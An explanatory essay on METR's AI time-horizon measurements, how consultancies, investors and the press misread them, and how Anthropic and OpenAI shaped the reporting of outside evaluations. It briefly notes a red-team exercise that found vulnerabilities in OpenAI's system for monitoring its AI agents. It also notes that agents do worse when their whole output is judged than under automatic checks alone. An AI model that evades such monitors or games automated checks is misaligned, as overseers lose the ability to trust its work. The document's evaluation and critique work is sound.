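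But METR also said in the post that the best agents could not reliably handle "even relatively low-skill, computer-based work like remote executive assistance". It reported that models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could "only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long". In the accompanying research paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues put the same model's 50% horizon at around 50 minutes. The tasks METR said the model could complete reliably were therefore perhaps ten times shorter than the horizon on its graph.

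METR had good reason to trust the trend more than any single measurement. When the horizon doubles every seven months, even a large error in measuring it makes only a modest difference to when it reaches a given length. METR calculated that if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival dates would move by only about two years (ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months). In January 2026, Kwa still stood by two results: the long-run doubling time, which he gave as six to seven months, and the forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. He did not think the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much, but business readers usually want that figure because they are choosing what to hand over to a model this year.

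### McKinsey's two hours

In *The agentic organization*, Sukharevsky, Krivkovich and colleagues (2025) describe companies in which small human teams supervise large numbers of AI agents. A sidebar traces the history of operating models from farming through factories and computers to AI. They write that AI could, at the time, "reliably complete" tasks of about two hours, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 and roughly every four months from 2024. They add that AI "could potentially complete four days of work without supervision by 2027".

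The figures match METR's. The highest horizon METR had published when the article appeared was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, measured at a 50% success rate. McKinsey has therefore applied METR's word "reliably" to a task length at which the model fails half the time. A manager who gives a model ten two-hour software tasks should expect about five failures, and somebody has to check all ten to find them. At an 80% success rate, which still allows one failure in five, the figure would have been 25 minutes.

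Four eight-hour days are 32 hours, which is 16 times two hours, or four doublings. Counting from September 2025, four doublings take until January 2027 at one every four months, and until January 2028 at one every seven. McKinsey's date of 2027 therefore fits the faster pace and narrowly misses on the slower one. Starting from 25 minutes instead of two hours, reaching 32 hours takes 6.3 doublings, which at the faster pace means October 2027, still within McKinsey's year. The mistake about reliability therefore makes AI look about five times more capable than it was at the stated reliability, but moves the forecast by less than a year at the faster pace.

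McKinsey's phrase "without supervision" is harder to defend. METR had already used "independently" and "autonomously", but a 50% horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, not whether people can stop checking its work. Kwa wrote that some tasks, especially those where failure has serious consequences or is hard to notice, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, but no one has a time horizon for that standard.

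The sidebar then compares AI's progress to a career, from an intern who needs constant supervision, through a mid-tenure employee, to "perhaps, a senior executive who can shape and drive strategies". METR compares AI to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project and gets a self-contained task with clear instructions, so a longer time horizon doesn't imply the ability to do an executive's job. METR's tasks also come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas McKinsey's main illustration is a bank where AI agents recommend houses, underwrite mortgages and draw up contracts.

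McKinsey hedges the forecast with "could potentially", and the sidebar makes it conditional on regulation and continued progress. The body of *The agentic organization* is even more cautious. It calls human oversight "essential" and predicts that the amount of oversight people can provide will limit how many agents a company can use. Both points are hard to reconcile with four days of unsupervised work, but readers of the whole article will get a more sensible picture than those who see only the sidebar.

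Some people saw only the sidebar's claims. A newsletter, The Scaffold, quoted both of McKinsey's sentences in full, then dropped the "perhaps" when it described a "progression—from intern-level to mid-tenure to senior executive capability". It otherwise copied McKinsey accurately, including the word "reliably", so its readers could not tell from it that the two hours came with a 50% failure rate.

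### Sequoia's century

A few months later, Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay for founders, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The firm defined AGI loosely as "the ability to figure things out" and acknowledged that this was an investor's definition, not a technical one. It based its forecast mainly on METR's trend. If the doubling every seven months continues, Sequoia wrote, agents should be able to "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take a human expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

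Sequoia avoids McKinsey's mistake about reliability by saying that current agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes, close to METR's 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at an 80% success rate. The table repeats the calculation from that starting point in January 2026, counting 8 working hours in a day and 2,000 in a year. METR said in 2025 that it was fairly confident only that the pace was between one and four doublings a year, so the table also shows that range.

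| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date at one doubling every seven months | Date at one to four doublings a year | Sequoia's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | 4 | May 2028 | 2027 to 2030 | 2028 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 12 | Early 2033 | 2029 to 2038 | 2034 |
| Century (200,000 hours) | 18.6 | Late 2036 | 2030 to 2044 | 2037 |

Sequoia's arithmetic is roughly right, although its date for a year's work is about a year later than the trend implies. But it extends the trend far beyond what METR can measure reliably. When the essay came out, METR was short of tasks longer than two hours, as Kwa acknowledged that month. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A working year is 125 times that limit, and a working century is 12,500 times. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a person, so it could never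 measure the length of a century-long task, because nobody works for a hundred years.

It isn't clear what such a horizon would mean either. Kwa pointed out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no feedback. METR has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a human, so according to Kwa there is no right answer.

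Sequoia's examples of a century of work include cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and going through every customer support ticket ever filed. METR does not count this kind of work as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and does the same for a search through a huge amount of text, because many people or many copies of a model could split the job. A company could start reading its old support tickets with AI today, without waiting until 2037. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

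The essay also confuses the time a task takes a person with the time an agent runs. Its forecast correctly refers to tasks "that take human experts" a day or a year. Near the end, though, it tells founders that their agents "can probably work reliably for ~30 minutes", which sounds like running time. Its opening story, about an agent that finds a job candidate, ends with "Total time: 31 minutes", which is the agent's running time. Kwa put this confusion first on his list. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time, and we can't infer an agent's horizon from the fact that it ran for two hours.

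Both firms stand to gain from enthusiasm about AI, since McKinsey advises companies on adopting it and Sequoia invests in companies that sell it. But neither text shows why its writers chose their wording. Someone who read METR's post quickly could easily write "reliably" by mistake, and Sequoia started from a more careful figure than McKinsey did, though it reached a more spectacular conclusion.

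### What a horizon is worth to an employer

Kwa also notes that the horizon varies enormously with the type of work, which matters for business use. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. On those figures, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes for such tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. McKinsey's phrase "tasks that AI can reliably complete" does not distinguish between types of work.

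Doubling the horizon does not halve the human labour either. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix. Kwa wrote that researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and fixing to convert a horizon into hours saved. That requires something like screen recordings, and METR's graph contains no such data.

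He also thought the tasks might make the models look more capable than they are. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when a program confirms that it has succeeded. A developer could use any task that METR can score automatically, or a close imitation of it, in training. A gradable test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance therefore needs more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies make, and Kwa described making them as hard. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying only on automatic checks.

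In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. By then METR had addressed many of the misreadings on its website, where it answered "No" to the question of whether an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs. METR published these clarifications after McKinsey's article came out, and readers who saw the two-hour figure in the article would have had no particular reason to look for them.

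### Objections to the measure itself

Some critics think that the measurement itself has problems, apart from how others have misused it. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that human working time could serve as a general scale of difficulty for machines, because AI fails at some tasks that people do in seconds, while computers do others instantly. On this view, the graph depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

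METR replies that, within its collection of tasks, human time predicts very well whether a model will succeed. This is a strong answer for software but a weak one for work in general, as the results for screen-based tasks show. It can fail even within software. Kwa noted that OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why OpenAI had found no relationship.

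Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the scale more closely, with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

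This especially affects the 80% figures. GPT-5's 25 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 27 both fall in the flat stretch, where a tiny change in success rate could change the horizon a lot, and Sequoia's starting point of 30 minutes is at the edge of it. Rapid doubling therefore doesn't necessarily mean equally rapid progress. But the result doesn't imply that growth must slow beyond 30 minutes, and the later measurements show no sign that it did.

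The human timings are another weak point. METR ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Some tasks also have few or no successful timings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports Kwa's view that the trend is much firmer than the figure for any one model, such as McKinsey's two hours.

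Neither analysis rules out a bias that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa reported a similar worry from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham. Human times for most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured, so if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

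### Faster than the trend, then off the scale

By most accounts, progress sped up. In August 2025, the forum user ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's horizon. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

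If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little under three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was well above three hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March she considered her forecasts for software far too cautious. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the confidence interval was so wide.

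An interval that wide is a sign that METR was running out of hard tasks. When a model completes nearly everything in a test, the test can't measure how good the model is. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. Within weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the models had nearly exhausted the enlarged version too. In March METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements, and in May it added the warning about readings above 16 hours. Anyone who quoted a horizon during these months needed to include the date and the version of the test.

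In METR's next major revision, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. The team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Putting McKinsey's four-month doubling time for the period since 2024 into Sequoia's calculation, with the same 30-minute starting point, gives a day's work in May 2027, a year's in January 2030 and a century's in early 2032. Sequoia's forecast is more conservative than that, though it sounds extravagant. The difference reflects the weakness of long extrapolations as much as Sequoia's caution, since changing the doubling time by three months moves the last date by nearly five years.

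For the update, METR measured models' speed on checkable tasks and also tested them on work that calls for judgement and matters for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of the tests involving judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

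Newsroom America's account shows how a summary can understate a result. It says near the top that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. It mentions only in the last paragraph that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Readers who stop after the first few lines will conclude that models can't do the job, and will miss that they have improved quickly and are close to the bar. The article also says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months, and the faster pace came from later models.

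### What happens inside the companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data on how its models handle tasks its employees assign, and reported worse results than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used this data to make the most direct attack yet on forecasts from the time horizon. Naam compared OpenAI's internal figures, and similar ones from Google, with what METR's trend would predict for the same models at an 80% success rate. The prediction was 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam calculated a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

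Naam thinks that tests a machine can score will always favour clear-cut tasks. He doesn't accuse METR of carelessness, and he credits it with trying to fix this. But he argues that forecasters should now switch to data from real work, where he finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied.

One side of the comparison is weak, though. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR's units, not from a METR measurement, and the result is well above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its own test. Naam discusses three objections in his essay: that the index may be the wrong measure to convert, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those of the two companies he could examine, and that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. The last could matter a great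 deal, because if no one can fulfill a fifth of the requests in a company, no model will ever reach 80%, and every model's 80% horizon will be close to zero, however good the model is. This is Kwa's problem of broken tasks at a lower threshold. The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle, because the company has not released comparable data and blacked out most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

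Part of the gap may also come from the people being timed. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, and METR believes that they take longer than someone who does equivalent work every day. A company that estimates how long its own staff would need will therefore get a shorter time for the same work. This probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold difference, though, and METR has also found that performance drops on messy work.

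The business forecasts were probably too slow for benchmark tasks, but they were too optimistic for tasks from real employees. At a 50% success rate on benchmark tasks, a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, doubling every four months, would reach McKinsey's four working days (32 hours) by about August. Sequoia's forecast of a reliable day by 2028 also looks late, if Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend is anywhere near right. On real employees' tasks, even Sequoia's starting point was too high. It assumed 30 minutes in January, more than double OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes in autumn 2026. McKinsey's forecast of four days of unsupervised work could still come true in 2027, but that would need a horizon at least 160 times longer than OpenAI's current one, at a success rate that few managers would accept without supervision. Nobody has yet built a task that could test the forecasts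 of a year or a century.

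## How AI companies report outside evaluations of their own models

Developers can influence evaluations of their own models before publication, whereas McKinsey and Sequoia could change METR's result only after METR had published it. A developer decides what the evaluators may see, often reads their draft and may have the right to remove parts of it. It then writes its own account of the findings and chooses which figures to quote. The best-documented case is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026, where outsiders can compare a private estimate with the sentence the company published.

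### Who controls access and publication

The terms of outside reviews differ even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions and made only minor changes after the company commented. The reviewers relied solely on the risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could truthfully tell customers that METR had reviewed the report, but many of them would imagine a much deeper check.

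That review came out on 20 October. Five days earlier, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news editor, 春夏冬 (2026), reported that the team had six members and wrote in the headline that Anthropic held no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. That is better than the earlier terms, but a company that cannot veto a report may still be able to redact it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment that METR published on 5 November.

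METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It has made similar disclosures before. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

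Google and Meta took part in a larger exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. Except where the public report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, so readers can still judge most of the reasoning for themselves.

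A company can also limit what evaluators see. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic gave more access than METR expected in the autumn assessment, although the company could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not reached a conclusion about that division. Outsiders know that the assessment was narrower than planned only because METR mentioned the dropped check.

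METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it can't do this kind of work unless a developer gives it access.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, in which it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered an overall speed-up greater than two "plausible".

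Anthropic's public sentence puts the acceleration of its research from AI at "less than two". It leaves out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about whether the true figure was above or below two, so it understates the chance that AI had already doubled the speed of the company's research. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This seems right, because "less than two" also covers much lower figures, such as 1.2.

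Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, also uses a factor of two in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold only if overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A company that reports "not yet by a factor of 2" is telling readers that it is still below a similar threshold, so they need to know if it is only just below.

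METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The press could not have found this out in August, because the public version of Anthropic's report did not include the estimate. It did contain signs of doubt, which careful readers found. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accurately reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, and that the company was less certain about the risks than before. A blog commentary published on 15 August, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but "with noticeably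 less conviction", because its models had outgrown its best tests.

They had to wait twelve weeks for METR's figure. The information was even older by then, because the August report covered events only up to 15 July, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is authorised to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

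Nobody has documented why Anthropic chose the narrower wording. It had an obvious interest in appearing to be below two, which could explain the choice. But its best estimate was below two, and it believed the true figure was probably lower still, so someone asked "Have we reached two?" could honestly have written "not yet". Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish the 1.97 despite having the right to redact non-public information, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide the number.

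### What METR found inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

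Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

This estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that analysts can follow progress even after models have mastered the easier tests. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

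Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models. METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other distributions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The result is much weaker than the confidence interval suggests, because a speed-up of 1.1 would hardly be noticeable.

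When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. However, the unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

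METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

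The August and November figures measure different things. As Benzinga reported it, the August statement compared Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore both be true. Anthropic's private estimate is a stronger reason to criticize the August wording.

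### The missing evidence

METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended them in an X post, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details had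 commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The defence has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because anyone who worries that AI is developing too fast should not want a company to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the defence seems stronger for a training technique than for a forecast, and only Anthropic and METR know how much of each the missing material contained.

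Cotra had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Writing for herself and not for METR, where she works, she argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

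Readers may also imagine that missing evidence is stronger than it is. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make and has a better case in private. METR may well have more evidence for the acceleration. But it also warned that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations" and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain, so an unredacted report might not settle the argument.

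For its October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR received both the full and redacted drafts, so it could see what was withheld from the public. But it doesn't always judge whether omissions are justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument in the February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

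### How the press and commentators retold the finding

AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR had estimated how fast the models were improving, mostly from tests with clear answers. The word "around" signals some uncertainty, but AP's sentence omits the estimate's range and its restriction to well-specified tasks. A reader could also take the sentence to mean that Anthropic was releasing models twice as often.

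Other outlets included more in their headlines. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) limits the claim with the word "benchmark". The headline of Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) mentions both the tests and the restricted evidence in 13 words: "Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence". Lack of space therefore doesn't explain why so many other headlines omit the conditions.

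EconoTimes misleadingly says in its subheading that METR "cited no decisive evidence" that AI drove the gain. METR was unsure, but it also could not publish most of what it had found informative. Anyone who reads only the subheading is likely to think METR looked for evidence and found little.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) includes the type of task, the effect of different analyses, the lower figure for all developers and the redactions in only a few paragraphs. It says Anthropic redacted "much" of the most informative evidence, where METR said "a majority", but this makes little difference to what a reader would conclude. Bot Mutiny also kept nearly every condition, but it says the public has to rely on METR's judgement "more than would be ideal", omitting the "much" that appears in the version Brinsa quotes.

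| Text | Limits the claim to tests or well-specified tasks? | Gives a range? | Mentions the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, opening sentence | No | No | No |
| EconoTimes, headline and subheading | Yes | Mentions uncertainty but gives no figures | No |
| Radar Digital, headline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lorica, summary | Yes | 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 for all developers | Yes |
| Bot Mutiny, full article | Yes | 1.3 to 3 | Yes |
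| Cotra, list of findings | Names the index but calls the result "capabilities progress" | No | Yes |
| Mowshowitz, main conclusions | No | 1.3 to 3, labelled "CI" | Yes |

Mowshowitz warns of "wide uncertainty", but he also calls METR's range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, which makes an informal judgement look like a measurement. METR did not calculate 1.3 and 3; they were figures that would not have surprised its staff. The calculated interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applied only to the AECI trend.

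Mowshowitz and Lorica both report that METR saw nothing likely to stop further acceleration. Lorica limits this to the next year. Mowshowitz gives no time limit in his list of conclusions, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction matters because a finding of no obstacles is particularly hard to trust when readers can't see where the evaluators looked.

Cotra took the finding furthest. She did not work on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her aim was to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the company's models are improving twice as fast. She treats AI capability as the product of two things: the computing power used in training, and the improvements in method that let developers get more from it. If training compute grows at rate *c* and methods improve at rate *m*, capability grows at *m* + *c*. To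 double that without adding compute any faster, methods must improve at a new rate *m*′:

*m*′ = 2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*

Methods therefore have to improve 2 + *c*/*m* times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute as much as methods did, the factor is 3, and if it contributed half as much, the factor is 2.5. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

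Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra points out that this is close to the estimate of Anthropic's staff, who say internal models make them about 12 times faster. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that being 12 times as productive at one's desk is very different from improving models 12 times as fast, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Cotra's calculation allows for this difference and is a reasonable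 attempt to connect the two numbers, but a rough model and a rough poll could agree by chance. Her subtitle also says that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She calls the extrapolation naive, but METR had published no forecasts for future models, and its evidence concerned well-specified tasks.

In the same week, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The S-1 came out before METR's assessment, so the statement can't be a retelling of the published version, and nothing public shows whether METR's work influenced the wording.

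"May imminently meet" is much closer to the private August estimate than "not yet by a factor of 2" was. It is also defensible against Cotra's reading. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used the average pace of a particular period, which may have been slow. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, and METR's estimate to well-specified tasks. METR's report makes it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold but doesn't establish it, since a figure of 1.3 would not have surprised METR.

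Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's conclusion and puts "(METR)" after her name. She works there, but she had written that her opinions were her own, not METR's. Someone who read only the quotation could easily believe that METR had formally declared the threshold crossed.

### When the outside finding is unfavourable

Six months earlier, METR had been much more critical of Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its May review, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish" it. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports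 that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The company also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automated all of it, which METR went on to investigate in the autumn.

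The sentence "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would have been accurate but seriously misleading. There is no sign that Anthropic described the review that way. METR published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that readers use the original. Without that version, the corrected risk report would have made the evidence look adequate from the start.

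Other companies have also acted on criticism, though it can be hard to confirm how fully. METR's *Updates* lists a 2025 post on its recommendations for OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. In October 2026 METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's summary says that OpenAI reported patching those that affected its live systems, but that METR had not verified this. Shortening this to "OpenAI fixed the problems METR found" would omit that the claim is OpenAI's own and that it covers only live systems.

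The developer's account of an evaluation is sometimes clearer than the evaluator's. When a forum user asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato answered that it was the "thinking" version, agreed that METR's report should have said so, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point.

### One model, two scores

If an evaluator has produced two results, a company can quote the more flattering one without removing or rewording anything. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's reasoning tests, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize gave both figures, as did Mowshowitz in his review of the model that month.

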